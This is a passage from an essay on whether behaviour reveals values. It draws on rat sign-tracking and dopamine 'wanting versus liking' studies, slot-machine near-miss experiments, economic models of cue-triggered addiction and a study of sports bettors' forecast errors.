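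The food comes whether or not the rat gnaws the lever, so it is hard to call the gnawing a mistake. If the rat's reward function counts only food, and it collects every pellet afterwards, its regret is zero. If the reward function also counts effort, the energy spent gnawing is a small loss. The lever presses measure how strongly a cue attracts the animal, but they don't show that the attraction harms it in any way that matters.

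### Food half the time

In most autoshaping experiments, food follows the lever every time. In 2013, Patrick Anselme, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported two experiments that made the food uncertain. In one condition, food followed a random half of the lever's appearances. In another, the number of sugar pellets varied from one to three. A third condition combined the two. The rats sign-tracked more under uncertainty, especially in the combined condition. On the traditional view, a cue becomes more attractive the more reliably it predicts food, so uncertainty should have weakened the rats' interest in the lever.

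The second experiment switched rats from certain to uncertain food, and their sign-tracking rose. Comparing the same rats before and after the switch guards against the possibility that one group happened to contain rats more prone to sign-tracking. Sign-tracking can also grow with practice, so this experiment is weaker evidence on its own, but the first experiment's comparison between groups addresses that problem.

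Heck and colleagues describe the effect as robust and report it in several species. Animals also respond more to the cue when the gaps between trials vary than when they are fixed. But uncertainty made goal-trackers approach the dish less in experiments where the cue was a light or a tone, which a rat can't easily handle. When the cue is a lever, many rats shift from the dish to the lever. An experimenter who recorded only visits to the dish could conclude that uncertain food is less motivating.

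In *Initial uncertainty in Pavlovian reward prediction persistently elevates incentive salience*, Robinson, Anselme and colleagues (2014) began with uncertain food and later made the lever a nearly perfect signal of it. The animals' stronger attraction to the lever persisted. Uncertainty also attracted them to levers that would normally be too far removed from the food, or too risky as signals of it, to be attractive. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the sights and sounds of gambling might acquire their appeal in a similar way. Heck and colleagues cite a comparable result in pigeons. Birds trained with uncertain food pecked at a cue far more than birds trained with predictable food, and continued to do so when the experimenters replaced the cue with a new one.

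### Dopamine, wanting and liking

Most researchers in this field think animals respond more to uncertain food because they want it more, not because they enjoy it more. Their reasons come from experiments on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that many people still associate with pleasure.

Rats cannot report pleasure, so researchers look for signs of it in their faces. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats react in similar ways. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Terry Robinson (not the Mike Robinson of the lever experiments) and Berridge (2024) describe how this measure changed their minds. They had expected drugs that block dopamine to reduce rats' signs of liking for sugar, but the drugs made no difference. Berridge and colleagues then destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant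 brain regions of some rats. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own, but they reacted normally when an experimenter put a sweet solution into their mouths.

The rats' facial expressions could change. After the researchers paired the sweet taste with illness, the same rats learned to gape at it. A drug that makes food more palatable without acting through dopamine increased their signs of liking. Stimulating the dopamine system in other rats made them pursue and eat more food without showing more enjoyment of it.

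Heck and colleagues describe mice that cannot make dopamine because of a genetic defect. They starve in a cage full of good food unless a daily drug replaces the dopamine. Weakness does not explain this, since they can climb the walls of the cage. If someone helps them eat, they still prefer sugar to blander food. Robinson and Berridge report that patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate milkshakes normally, and that drugs which suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward but not how much they like it.

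In well-trained sign-trackers, a burst of dopamine follows the lever's appearance, whereas goal-trackers show little or none. Blocking dopamine while rats learn prevents sign-tracking but does not affect goal-tracking. Since both groups know that food is coming, the burst seems to reflect the lever's attraction more than the knowledge of what it predicts.

Morrison and colleagues tested whether that attraction depends on the rat still wanting the food. After training, they gave half of their rats sugar water and then an injection that made them ill. The other half had the sugar and the illness on different days. When the lever next appeared, without sugar, the rats that had learned to associate sugar with illness went to the dish less but did not approach the lever any less. In a later drinking test, many of these rats refused sugar altogether.

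This closely resembles C at her machine. The experiment shows that a cue can keep its pull after its reward is gone, but not that uncertainty strengthens the pull, because food followed the lever every time during training. The uncertainty experiments measured what rats did to the lever and the dish, not their facial reactions to the sugar. The claim that uncertain food increases wanting without adding pleasure is therefore an inference. The reasoning is roughly that uncertainty increases sign-tracking, sign-trackers release more dopamine when food is uncertain, and in other experiments more dopamine came with more wanting but no more liking.

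The inference is reasonable, but uncertainty could affect pleasure without involving dopamine. For example, a pellet might taste better after two disappointments. Filming the rats' faces as they ate under both schedules would help to settle this. But facial reactions reflect only the taste of sugar in the mouth, so they would miss any pleasure a rat might take in the anticipation or the gnawing itself. Player A's enjoyment of the slot machine likewise had little to do with the moment of being paid.

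### Rival explanations of the extra presses

Even the inference from more pressing to more wanting can be disputed. As Heck and colleagues point out, the original theory of incentive salience holds that a cue attracts an animal in proportion to the reward it predicts. A lever followed by food half the time should then be half as attractive as one always followed by food. The theory needs an addition to explain why it is more attractive. One possibility is that uncertainty amplifies wanting beyond what the expected food would justify, and that repeated exposure makes the dopamine system lastingly more sensitive, as addictive drugs do. On this account, the rat's attraction to the lever is out of proportion to what the lever offers, so "bias" seems a natural word for it.

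Anselme (2025) argues that wanting determines what an animal approaches, while uncertainty adds vigour through a partly different process. In the later review, he and his co-authors suggest that the body responds to an unreliable cue as it would to a difficulty, by mobilising effort through stress hormones and noradrenaline. Moderate amounts of these hormones also increase dopamine activity, so the extra dopamine may be partly a side effect. Similarly, a person can press harder on an unreliable doorbell without becoming fonder of it. Anselme also co-authored the 2013 and 2014 experiments, which presented the same kind of lever-pressing as enhanced incentive salience. Direct evidence for the stress mechanism in autoshaping with uncertain food would considerably strengthen his newer interpretation.

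A further explanation comes from the theory that dopamine signals *prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it predicted. Let *V* be the prediction when the lever appears, and let *r* be 1 if food follows and 0 if it does not. After each trial the animal corrects its prediction by a fraction *α* of the error:

new *V* = *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*).

If food always follows, *V* rises to 1 and the error falls to 0. If food follows half the time, *V* stays near 0.5, and each trial produces an error of about half a pellet, positive when food arrives and negative when it doesn't. When food has probability *p* and *V* equals *p*, the average squared error is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when food is certain and peaks at 0.25 when *p* is one half. The errors continue as long as food is uncertain, so the animal keeps learning and the dopamine signal persists.

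However, these errors cancel out on average, and the prediction of 0.5 is correct. The rat has no false belief, and nothing in the equation makes it press harder. Heck and colleagues similarly object that a learning signal does not explain the direction or intensity of behaviour without some account of motivation. One possible addition is that animals learn more from good surprises than from bad ones. If *α* were twice as large for good surprises, *V* would settle around two thirds instead of a half, and the rat would overestimate its chances much as player B does. Heck and colleagues cite computer models in which large prediction errors lead to lopsided learning of this general kind. The same unending errors could therefore accompany an accurate belief or a false one, and we could not tell which by counting lever presses.

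The most favourable explanation is that the rat is searching for information. Heck and colleagues give the example of a dog whose owner pretends to throw a stick and hides it. The dog, which had been watching the throwing arm, starts to sniff about. When a cue stops being reliable, there is often something to find out, and an animal that investigates may discover it. On this explanation, the rat's attention to the lever is adaptive.

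So the same presses are called a "bias" under one explanation and "adaptive" under another. The two labels are compatible, because amplified wanting is a claim about how the behaviour works, while the search for information is a claim about why it evolved. Rats might have evolved a stronger attraction to unreliable cues because it leads them to investigate those cues. Heck and colleagues write of a mechanism that "biases organisms toward exploration and information-seeking", where the verb means only that the mechanism makes such behaviour more likely, which need not disadvantage the animal.

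Some evidence helps to distinguish between the mechanisms. If rats press only because the cue poses a difficulty, or because there is something to learn, they should press less once the lever becomes a reliable signal, and prediction errors should fade too. In Robinson and colleagues' experiments the attraction persisted, which fits a lasting change in the dopamine system better than it fits any of these explanations alone. This is not decisive, because an animal that has met an unreliable cue may have reason to stay alert in case it becomes unreliable again. Heck and colleagues conclude that several processes probably combine, with effort and dopamine producing the immediate vigour and gradual sensitisation producing the persistence. That seems a fair reading, given that most of the experiments were not designed to separate these processes.

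### Pressing harder and choosing

Heck and colleagues write that, given a choice, animals "almost never prefer uncertain rewards over certain ones", whereas one would expect animals to choose an uncertain lever if uncertainty made it more desirable. The researchers take the animals' choices as a sign that uncertainty is unpleasant, something to overcome rather than seek. On this view, a rat would work harder for uncertain food when no other food is available and avoid it when it can.

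An animal that prefers a pellet every time to the same pellet half the time may only be choosing more food. Its preference shows a dislike of uncertainty itself only if the two options provide the same amount on average. Still, if a rat presses the uncertain lever more but chooses the certain one when offered both, an observer who wants to know what it values must decide whether to trust its vigour or its choice. Most people would trust the choice, because it involves a comparison, whereas pressing is a response to whatever is in front of the animal. Trusting C's decision in the morning over her conduct in the evening relied on the same kind of premise.

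Thomas Zentall and Jessica Stagner reported in 2011 that pigeons would choose a gamble even when it brought them less food. If a pigeon pecked on one side, it had a one in five chance of seeing a colour that was always followed by ten pellets. Otherwise it saw a different colour and got nothing. If it pecked on the other side, it always got three pellets. The gamble averaged two pellets, a third less than the safe option, yet the pigeons came to prefer it strongly. Zentall and his colleagues call this "suboptimal choice".

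These results probably do not show that animals like uncertainty itself. The pigeon could tell at once from the colours whether food was coming, and in related experiments where the colours carried no such information, pigeons chose the side that gave more food. They seem to be attracted by the occasional appearance of a perfectly reliable sign of a large meal, and surprisingly little deterred by the more frequent sign of no food. The lever in the rat experiments was different, because it left the rat uncertain until food did or did not arrive. So it is quite possible that animals dislike uncertainty that lasts until the end but are still drawn to gambles in which a signal shows them a win before the food arrives.

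The pigeons are a much better candidate for the word "bias" than the rats, because the pigeons' choices lose them food. If the reward function counts pellets, each choice of the gamble has a regret of one pellet. Someone could add a value for good news to the reward function, large enough to outweigh the lost pellet, and the pigeon would then be choosing correctly. Economists did the same when they proposed a utility of gambling. One could object that the pigeon is hungry, needs food, and cannot use the news to get more of it in the experiment. Those are good reasons to count only pellets, but they are claims about what is good for a pigeon, which the record of its pecks does not show.

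Experiments on human attention avoid part of this difficulty by giving people a goal. Heck and colleagues describe a task in which participants look for a diamond among circles and earn points for answering quickly and correctly. One circle is coloured, and its colour indicates how many points are at stake. Looking at the coloured circle only slows them down. Several teams have found that a colour leading to either 500 points or 10, with equal probability, distracts people more than a colour with a predictable value. The effect can persist after the experimenters tell participants that the colour predicts nothing, although in one study it faded after the first block of trials.

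The distraction is easy to call a bias here because the participants have agreed to try for points and it slows them down. Assuming that they want points is as uncontroversial as assuming that tennis players want to win. But the experiment measures only glances and delays of a fraction of a second. Nobody has yet linked dopamine release to this effect of uncertainty in people, and human studies have not systematically tested for the added vigour and persistence seen in animals.

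### Good for the species and good for this animal

Heck and colleagues give a plausible account of why animals might have evolved to be drawn to cues. Outside the laboratory, a cue is usually part of the reward or close to it, such as the smell of food or the movement of prey in the grass. An animal drawn to these cues will eat more often than one that waits. Persistence should help even more where food is scarce or irregular, and they cite computer simulations in which foragers with fewer and less predictable cues explored more variably and survived better.

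This implies little about the rat in the chamber, as an invented example shows. Suppose that continuing to search after finding nothing uses one unit of an animal's energy, and that in the wild it turns up food worth five units one time in three. Searching gains two thirds of a unit on average, so natural selection favours animals that do it. In an autoshaping chamber, where a computer determines at random whether food will come, the same search finds nothing and loses one unit every time. The tendency is an adaptation in both places, because the word refers to its history, but it benefits the animal only in the wild.

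Even in natural surroundings, selection can favor behavior that isn't good for the animal. Suppose that of every ten birds that search in the open, a hawk takes one before it breeds, and the other nine raise three chicks each. Ten cautious birds all survive and raise two each. The bold birds leave 27 chicks and the cautious ones 20, so boldness spreads even though it gets one bird in ten killed. A third chick may not make life better for the other nine, either. Selection depends on the number of descendants, while an animal's own reward function may depend on food, comfort or safety. (Selection usually works through the offspring of individuals, not for the benefit of the species, so "adaptive for the species" is a loose expression.) To argue that a pull is good for an animal because it evolved, one would need the premise that the animal values whatever increased its ancestors' offspring,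 and few people would accept that premise about themselves.

Depending on dopamine doesn't make a pull an error either. Eating also depends on dopamine, since mice without it starve beside their food, and that doesn't make eating a mistake.

Experiments on the mechanism can still separate pull from enjoyment, which no change in the slot machine's payback could do. When experimenters lower dopamine in a rat, the pull weakens but the rat's reactions to sugar stay intact. This is evidence against the claim that animals pursue rewards only to the extent that they enjoy them. It also makes a person like C believable, though it does not show whether her pull should count among her values.

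Heck and colleagues mention two experiments in which rats' wanting departed from what they had learned to expect. In one, rats learned that a lever signalled an unpleasantly salty solution in their mouths. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats were attracted to the lever at once, before they could find out that salt now tasted good. In the other, rats became strongly attracted to a metal rod that gave them electric shocks, because the experimenters stimulated a part of the brain called the central amygdala whenever the rats approached it. Wanting led the salt-deprived rats to something they needed and the other rats to pain, but calling only the second a mistake requires a judgement about what is good for a rat. Such a judgement is much harder to make about an evening's gambling than about salt or electric shocks.

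## Near-misses that feel bad and prompt more play

People, unlike rats, can say what they want and like, and researchers can ask them while they gamble. A near-miss is a losing outcome that looks close to a win, such as two cherries and a lemon on a machine that pays for three cherries. On an ordinary slot machine, it carries no information about the next spin. If near-misses please people less than other losses but make them more eager to play, they affect people much as the lever affects rats. Someone who responds to them this way would resemble player C.

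### A slot machine with two reels

Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, built a simplified slot machine with two reels, each showing the same six icons. The participant chose an icon on the left reel in half the trials, and the computer chose it in the rest. The right reel then spun for three to six seconds and slowed to a stop. The participant won 50 pence if it stopped with the chosen icon on the winning line. If the icon stopped one place above or below the line, the result was a near-miss, and anything further away was a full miss. Every participant had 10 wins, 20 near-misses and 30 full misses in 60 trials, whichever icons were chosen.

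Forty undergraduates who had answered an advertisement with the question "Do you enjoy gambling?" rated how pleased they were after each spin and how much they wanted to continue. When they had chosen the icon themselves, near-misses pleased them less than full misses did but gave them a stronger desire to continue. When the computer had chosen it, near-misses reduced their desire to continue.

Most of the increase came from near-misses in which the icon stopped just past the winning line. After these, the desire to continue averaged 0.18 standard deviations above the person's own mean, compared with 0.19 below it when the icon stopped one place short. A general attraction to anything that looks like a win would not explain this difference, or the effect of choosing the icon.

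Participants in this game could win money but not lose it, so if their reward functions included money, they were right to want another trial. The experiment shows that a near-miss can change the desire to keep playing, but that desire was not a mistake in this setting.

A second group of 15 people played 180 trials in a brain scanner. Wins increased activity in several regions, including the ventral striatum, which receives much of the brain's dopamine, and the anterior insula, which helps register the state of the body. Near-misses also activated these two regions more than full misses did. Clark and colleagues looked for this effect only in areas that responded to wins, so they could not tell whether near-misses affected other areas.

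The striatum and insula responded to near-misses regardless of who had chosen the icon, but in the first group near-misses increased the desire to continue only when participants had chosen it themselves. A response in these regions is therefore not enough to produce the desire. Activity in another region, the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, depended on who had chosen. The scanned participants did not rate their pleasure, so the evidence that near-misses feel bad comes from different people than the evidence that they activate win-related regions. Scanned participants whose insula responded more strongly to near-misses also reported a larger increase in desire, but with 15 people and a lenient statistical threshold this is only suggestive.

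Clark and colleagues suggest that near-misses exploit a way of learning that suits games of skill. A basketball player whose shot hits the rim has learned something useful for her next try. A slot-machine player who reacts the same way mistakes a chance result for progress. On this explanation, she has a false belief, like player B, and would lose interest if she stopped believing it. If she keeps playing without that belief, she is more like C. The ratings of pleasure and desire do not distinguish these two cases.

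### Wanting to play and playing

Most later studies found that near-misses increase people's stated desire to gamble. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 41 studies of near-misses and found nine that reported greater motivation to play. The evidence about pleasure was more mixed. Of nine studies that measured emotional responses, six found near-misses unpleasant or less rewarding, although one of these compared them with wins. Two found no difference from other losses, and one found that near-misses stopping short of the line were more pleasant than other losses.

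Jin and Yin (2026), in *Trait self-responsibility modulates neural responses to near-miss loss*, also found that near-misses increased motivation without feeling worse than full losses. From a larger group of students, they chose the 20 highest and 20 lowest scorers on a questionnaire about taking responsibility for their actions, and analysed 30 of them after excluding those with incomplete sessions or poor brain recordings. The students pressed a key to stop a pointer on a spinning wheel, unaware that the computer had already fixed the result. Both groups reported a stronger urge to go on after near-misses than after full losses. The high scorers rated near-misses slightly more pleasant than full losses (2.07 against 1.80 on a seven-point scale), while the low scorers' pleasantness ratings did not differ significantly. The students gave all these ratings from memory, once, after 384 trials.

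The evidence that near-misses make people play for longer is much weaker. Barton and colleagues found three studies in which near-misses extended a session and three in which they had no effect on how many times people played. After a near-miss, people bet more in one study, less in another and the same in a third. Barton and colleagues nevertheless describe longer play as a consistent finding.

*The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) examined the studies that people usually cite as evidence that near-misses prolong play. In a 2001 experiment by Kassinove and Schare, near-misses made up 15, 30 or 45 per cent of spins for different groups. The researchers then removed all wins and near-misses and counted how many more spins people took before they left. The averages were about 6, 10 and 7. But the spread within each group was larger than its average, so a few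 very persistent players could have produced the difference. The difference also appeared when nobody was seeing near-misses, which is puzzling. Papers such as *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* still repeat the claim that 30 per cent is the most effective rate.

The other main study, by Côté and colleagues in 2003, had a more interesting flaw. Its first phase contained 12 near-misses and 9 wins, and a near-miss came immediately before every win, so a player who had just seen a near-miss had a 9 in 12 chance of winning on the next spin. When the wins stopped, players who still saw near-misses continued for longer than players who did not. They had good reason to, because near-misses had usually been followed by a win. An observer unaware of this arrangement could easily have called their persistence a bias.

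Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which students paid 5 cents for each play and won 40 cents on one play in five. After 300 plays the wins stopped without warning. In their place, some students saw near-misses and the others saw losing patterns that looked less like a win. Of the 296 students who began, 178 reached this stage. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much longer they played. The paper calculates that the data were about 2.4 times as likely if near-misses had no effect as if they had one, which is only weak evidence of no effect. Two similar experiments with eight pigeons each were also inconclusive.

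Pisklak and colleagues found reason to doubt the test itself in a further experiment. Pigeons pecked eagerly at a coloured signal that food was coming, but after the food stopped, showing them this signal more often did not keep them working for longer. If even a reliable signal of food has no effect in this kind of test, a null result for near-misses is only weak evidence that they have no effect. Positive results from such tests are also harder to interpret.

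In two scratch-card experiments, everyone won 5 dollars on a first card, and the second card ended in either a near-miss or an ordinary loss. Participants then rated their urge to gamble and decided whether to buy another card with their winnings. *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour* (Stange, Graydon and Dixon, 2016) reports the first experiment, in which 64 students could buy a card for 2 dollars. The near-miss increased the urge, and 12 of the 33 people who saw it bought a card, compared with 8 of the 31 who saw an ordinary loss. The difference in purchases was not statistically significant, but within the near-miss group, people with a stronger urge were more likely to buy. Stange and colleagues suggested that near-misses might activate wanting without liking.

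Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Scratch Card Near-Miss Outcomes Increase the Urge to Gamble*, repeated the experiment with 137 students and registered their predictions in advance. This time a card cost the whole 5 dollars. The near-miss again increased the urge to gamble, to 35 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 26 after a loss. But only 11 of 69 people bought a card after the near-miss, compared with 14 of 68 after the loss, and the earlier link between urge and buying did not reappear. Contrary to what the skill explanation would predict, students who believed more strongly that they could control games of chance did not react more strongly to near-misses, although few of the students held such beliefs firmly.

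Across the two experiments, 23 of 102 people (about 23 per cent) bought a card after a near-miss, and 22 of 99 (about 22 per cent) did after a loss. The samples are small enough that the real difference could be about ten percentage points, and one near-miss may have less effect than the dozens that a player sees in an evening. Even so, the experiments show that greater stated desire does not guarantee more play.

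### From wanting to error

Suppose that better experiments established the effect on play. An argument from neuroscience to bias would then run as follows.

1. A near-miss increases a player's wanting to play, and she plays more as a result.
2. It does not increase her liking.
3. Only liking, or a considered desire, counts towards her good.
4. So the extra play is an error.

The argument depends on the assumptions that the extra play costs her money and that she has no considered desire for it. The first assumption is safe because the machine keeps 8 cents of every dollar.

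Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and so far only its first half has good support. Premise 2 is also empirical, but the usual ratings do not quite test it. Clark and colleagues asked how pleased people were with the result. A tennis player who loses a close point may be annoyed with the result and enjoy the next rally all the more. To test the premise properly, researchers would have to ask people how much they enjoyed the spins after a near-miss.

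Premise 3 is different, because no experiment of this kind could confirm or refute it. Player C gets 2 cents of enjoyment from a spin and feels a pull worth 11 cents, on a machine that returns 92 cents for each dollar. Let *k* be the share of the pull that counts towards her good. Her true gain from a spin, in cents, is then

92 + 2 + 11*k* − 100 = 11*k* − 6.

She loses 6 cents if *k* is 0, as premise 3 requires, but gains 5 if *k* is 1, as an economist who relies on revealed preference would assume. She breaks even when *k* is 6/11, or about 0.55. Better scanners and questionnaires could measure the 2 and the 11 more exactly, but not *k*. Premise 3 is therefore a normative assumption in both senses of the term, since nobody can deduce it from the player's behaviour and it is a claim about what is good for her.

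A normative premise can still be very plausible. When brain stimulation drew rats to an electrified rod, they got only pain from it, and hardly anyone would say that wanting the rod made the shocks good for them. A person in the same position would presumably beg someone to switch off the stimulation. But a slot-machine player's case is less extreme, and a premise that seems obvious for the rats may not hold for her.

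### Climbers, suspense and the meaning of a rating

People often pursue things that give them little pleasure. In *Because It Is There* (1999), the economist George Loewenstein drew on mountaineers' accounts of cold, fear, exhaustion and boredom to argue that such people want other things, such as mastery, meaning or the completion of a goal. A climber 200 metres below a summit may want to continue more than ever, even though she is enjoying the climb less than before. If only pleasure counted, it would be a mistake for her to go on.

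Premise 3 avoids this objection because it allows considered desires to count. The climber planned the trip, expected to suffer and will probably be glad that she kept going. But this reply changes the role of the neuroscience. The climber and player C both rate their pleasure low, and they differ in that the climber approves of her own motive. To call C's play a mistake, an observer then needs evidence about what C endorses when calm, which neither the brain scans nor the pleasure ratings supply.

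Near-misses may also add suspense that makes a whole session more enjoyable, even if each one is unpleasant when it happens. A football match in which one side hits the post three times is more exciting than one in which it never comes close, even for supporters who groan each time. Similarly, a machine on which every loss was obvious from the first reel would be dull. Testing this would require asking players how much they enjoyed whole sessions with and without near-misses, because ratings of single spins cannot capture such a benefit.

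The ratings are also behaviour, so treating them as reports of pleasure means assuming that people usually say what they feel. That assumption is modest, and Clark and colleagues' participants had no obvious motive to mislead anyone. It is harder to decide what they meant by "want". In the psychologists' sense, wanting is a pull that a person may not notice, whereas the question was about a desire that people could report. An answer given a few seconds after a near-miss is hardly a considered judgement, but it may not be a pure measure of the pull either.

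Brain activity alone cannot show whether a response is an error. Clark and colleagues call the response to near-misses "anomalous" because it occurs without any payment, which takes money as the standard. They also point out that activity in the striatum tends to reflect what an outcome is worth to the person rather than its objective value. If so, a strong response to a near-miss might show that the player values near-misses. Insula activity is also hard to interpret, because the insula responds to disgust and pain as well as to winning money.

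### Bernheim and Rangel's cue-triggered mistakes

Economists have a more developed version of the argument, about drugs. In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed that addicts often take a drug by mistake, that experience makes them more sensitive to the cues that trigger these mistakes, and that they understand this weakness and try to manage it.

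In their model a person is always in one of two states. In the "cold" state she weighs all the consequences of her choices, including the risk of losing control later. In the "hot" state, which cues can trigger, she takes the drug whatever her preferences are. Her preferences are the same in both states, so if she takes the drug in the hot state when she would have rejected it in the cold state, she makes a mistake by her own standards. At the start of each period she chooses how much to expose herself to cues by going where the drug is, avoiding such places or entering rehabilitation. Each use of the drug makes a hot state more likely the next time she is exposed, and abstaining gradually makes it less likely.

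A simplified example applies the idea to gambling. Suppose that an evening in a bar with slot machines is worth 10 dollars more to a woman than an evening at home. If the machines put her into a hot state, she plays a session that leaves her 36 dollars worse off. With *p* as the probability that this happens, going to the bar is worth

10 − 36*p*

dollars to her, compared with staying at home. She should go only if *p* is below about 0.28. If *p* is 0.2, she gains 2.80 dollars on average by going. After several sessions *p* might rise to 0.4, and going would then cost her 4.40 dollars on average, so she should spend her evenings elsewhere. (In the full model she also considers how a session tonight would affect *p* in the future.) She is rational about where she spends the evening, and mistaken only when she is at the machine.

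Bernheim and Rangel give a reason for treating the hot state as an error. They argue that the brain has a mechanism that forecasts pleasure by learning which cues precede good things. Addictive drugs act directly on this mechanism, so the forecast grows out of proportion to the pleasure that follows. On this account wanting is a kind of prediction, and it can be wrong in the way that player B's estimate of the payback is wrong. This improves on premise 3 because it explains *why* the pull should not count. It also draws on evidence from outside the brain: addicts describe their past use as a mistake, try to quit and fail, relapse when they meet old cues, and pay for ways to restrain themselves.

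The argument is harder to apply to near-misses. A slot machine puts no chemical into the brain, so the argument would need evidence that near-misses inflate a forecast of pleasure, and experiments so far have not measured such forecasts. Wanting also may not be a forecast of pleasure. Several animal researchers explained stronger responses to unreliable cues as extra effort or a search for information. If wanting serves to keep an animal searching, then strong wanting followed by little pleasure is not a failed prediction.

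Other economists have described the same behaviour without assuming that the person is making a mistake. In *A Cue-Theory of Consumption* (2001), David Laibson assumed that a cue makes the next dose more valuable to a person, as the smell of baking makes a cake more valuable to a passer-by. The person may still avoid the cue, because craving is unpleasant and satisfying it is expensive, but giving in is the right choice once the craving has started. The woman who avoids the bar fits this model as well as she fits Bernheim and Rangel's.

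Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made a more general objection in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argued that economic models describe choices, not the brain, so evidence from the brain cannot refute them. In standard economics, they said, "welfare" means what people choose, so someone who measures pleasure is measuring something else. Their own model of addiction treats temptation as part of a person's preferences. She would rather have fewer options, without the tempting one, because resisting it takes effort, and economists can infer this from her choices among sets of options.

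The objection is a fair warning against treating a brain scan as a measurement of welfare. But defining welfare as choice sets *k* at 1, which is as much a normative assumption as setting it at 0. Gul and Pesendorfer can reply that they are only defining a technical term. In that case, welfare in their sense is no longer a measure of whether playing is good for the gambler, which is what most people are asking.

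The hot state also has an empirical problem. A person who takes the drug regardless of her preferences should not respond to incentives. Yet Gene Heyman, in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), collected evidence that many addicts cut down or stop when the drawbacks of using increase, and some treatment programmes succeed by giving patients vouchers for drug-free tests. Bernheim and Rangel can answer that these patients respond while in the cold state, by staying away from cues. But the more often people resist when the drug is present, the less plausible complete compulsion becomes. A pull that competes with other motives, like C's 11 cents, fits this evidence better. It also makes the charge of error harder to defend, since a person who gives in to such a pull has weighed it against other motives.

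Bernheim and Rangel later made choice more central to their approach. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009) judges a person's welfare by her choices and, where those conflict, allows some to be excluded if evidence from psychology or neuroscience shows that she misunderstood her options or processed information about them wrongly. A choice to keep playing would probably be excluded if a near-miss had made her believe a win was due. If the near-miss had only made her want to play, excluding the choice would depend on whether wanting is a faulty forecast, which is the question in the earlier dispute.

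### Looking inside the player

Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result assumes that an observer knows everything a person would do but nothing about how she decides what to do. Armstrong has since proposed dropping the second assumption. People constantly judge themselves and others using small internal models, often only for a moment, such as "I want chocolate now", "he's being silly" or "I'm irrational around them". An observer who could find these models in a person's head would learn what she herself considers a goal and what she considers a lapse.

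Armstrong describes three ways an observer could learn the models. The observer could read them directly from the brain, or look for regret and surprise, which show that events did not match a model's predictions. The observer could also give special weight to what people say in certain circumstances, for example when they are sober, relaxed and speaking in confidence. Only the first way uses information that is missing from behaviour. Two people can act identically in every situation through different processes, as the three hypothetical players did over a range of paybacks.

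Suppose an observer could see that A presses the button because she expects to enjoy it, B because of a false estimate of the payback, and C because of a response to the lights that involves neither. The observer could then distinguish three players whose records are the same. He could also dismiss the strange accounts on which a player hates winning and always defeats her own aims, since nothing in her head would correspond to them. Existing methods are very far from this, but they can already identify some of the parts involved. Barton and colleagues describe a study of patients with brain damage. Near-misses no longer increased the desire to play in patients with damage to the insula, but they still did in patients with damage to the amygdala. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation among 15 people in a scanner.

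The observer would still need a rule for deciding which part to call the reward function. C's brain contains one process that draws her to the machine, another that produces pleasure when she wins and a third that underlies her judgement the next morning that the game isn't worth it. All three assign something like a score to playing. Two neuroscientists could agree on every connection between these processes and still disagree about which score represents her values, because the reward function isn't a structure they could discover. Armstrong's rule is to defer to the models people use to judge rationality. This is reasonable and would probably favour the morning judgement, but he acknowledges that the models can contradict each other and leaves that problem for later.

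Near-misses show why the choice of rule matters even for regret, which looks like a natural sign of a mistake. Jin and Yin asked students how far they agreed that they would have won if they had pressed the key a little faster or slower. On a seven-point scale, agreement averaged about 5.9 after a near-miss and 3.7 after a full loss. This belief was false, since the computer had fixed every result in advance. An observer who used it to identify the students' errors would conclude that they had pressed at the wrong moment and should try again.

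## Sports bettors who expect to break even

Player B kept playing the slot machine because he overestimated what it paid. Sports betting is a good place to look for real people who make the same mistake, because skill can matter there. Someone who follows a league closely has some reason to think he can pick winners. But to make money he has to beat the sportsbook (the firm that takes the bets), and in 2023 American sportsbooks kept an average of 9 cents of every dollar wagered.

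Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, set out to measure how much of this betting comes from error and how much from preference. The industry argues that bettors are like player A. Brown and colleagues' slides on the study quote a vice president of the American Gaming Association, the casinos' trade group, as saying of sports betting, "It is not an investment, it's an entertainment option."

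### Forecasts and results

In spring 2024 the researchers advertised on Facebook and Instagram for people who bet on sports at least once a week and had wagered at least 100 dollars in the past month. Participants had to link their accounts at up to six large sportsbooks to the study, so the researchers could see nearly every bet they made. They then answered three surveys over two months. The final sample of 444 people was 96 per cent male and mostly well paid, and the median participant wagered 153 dollars a week.

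In each survey, participants estimated how much they would gain or lose for every 100 dollars they wagered over the next 30 days. On average, they expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents per dollar. Their overestimate, *b* in the slot machine notation, was therefore about 7.5 cents per dollar, which is the whole cost of betting.

The comparison works for a group but hardly at all for one person, because a month's results depend heavily on luck. Chance alone gives the median bettor's monthly return a standard deviation of about 30 cents per dollar. With that much variation, a bettor who loses 7.5 cents per dollar on average would need roughly five years of records to show, at the usual level of statistical confidence, that he wasn't breaking even. His mistaken belief that he breaks even can therefore be reasonable.

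Brown and colleagues adjusted each person's forecast error for luck and careless answers to estimate how the error varies between people. They estimate that 9 per cent of participants were too pessimistic and 10 per cent overestimated their returns by more than 20 cents per dollar.

The errors were largest among people who bet on parlays, which pay only if several things all happen. Parlays cost more than they seem to. Suppose a bet with an even chance of winning pays $1.91 for each dollar staked, so that it returns 95.5 cents on average. A parlay on four such bets multiplies the payouts together, and its average return is 0.955 to the fourth power, or about 83 cents, so the sportsbook's cut rises from 4.5 cents to about 17. After adjusting for education, income and other differences, Brown and colleagues found that the heavier parlay bettors forecast returns only 3 cents per dollar lower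 than the others did, but earned 21 cents less.

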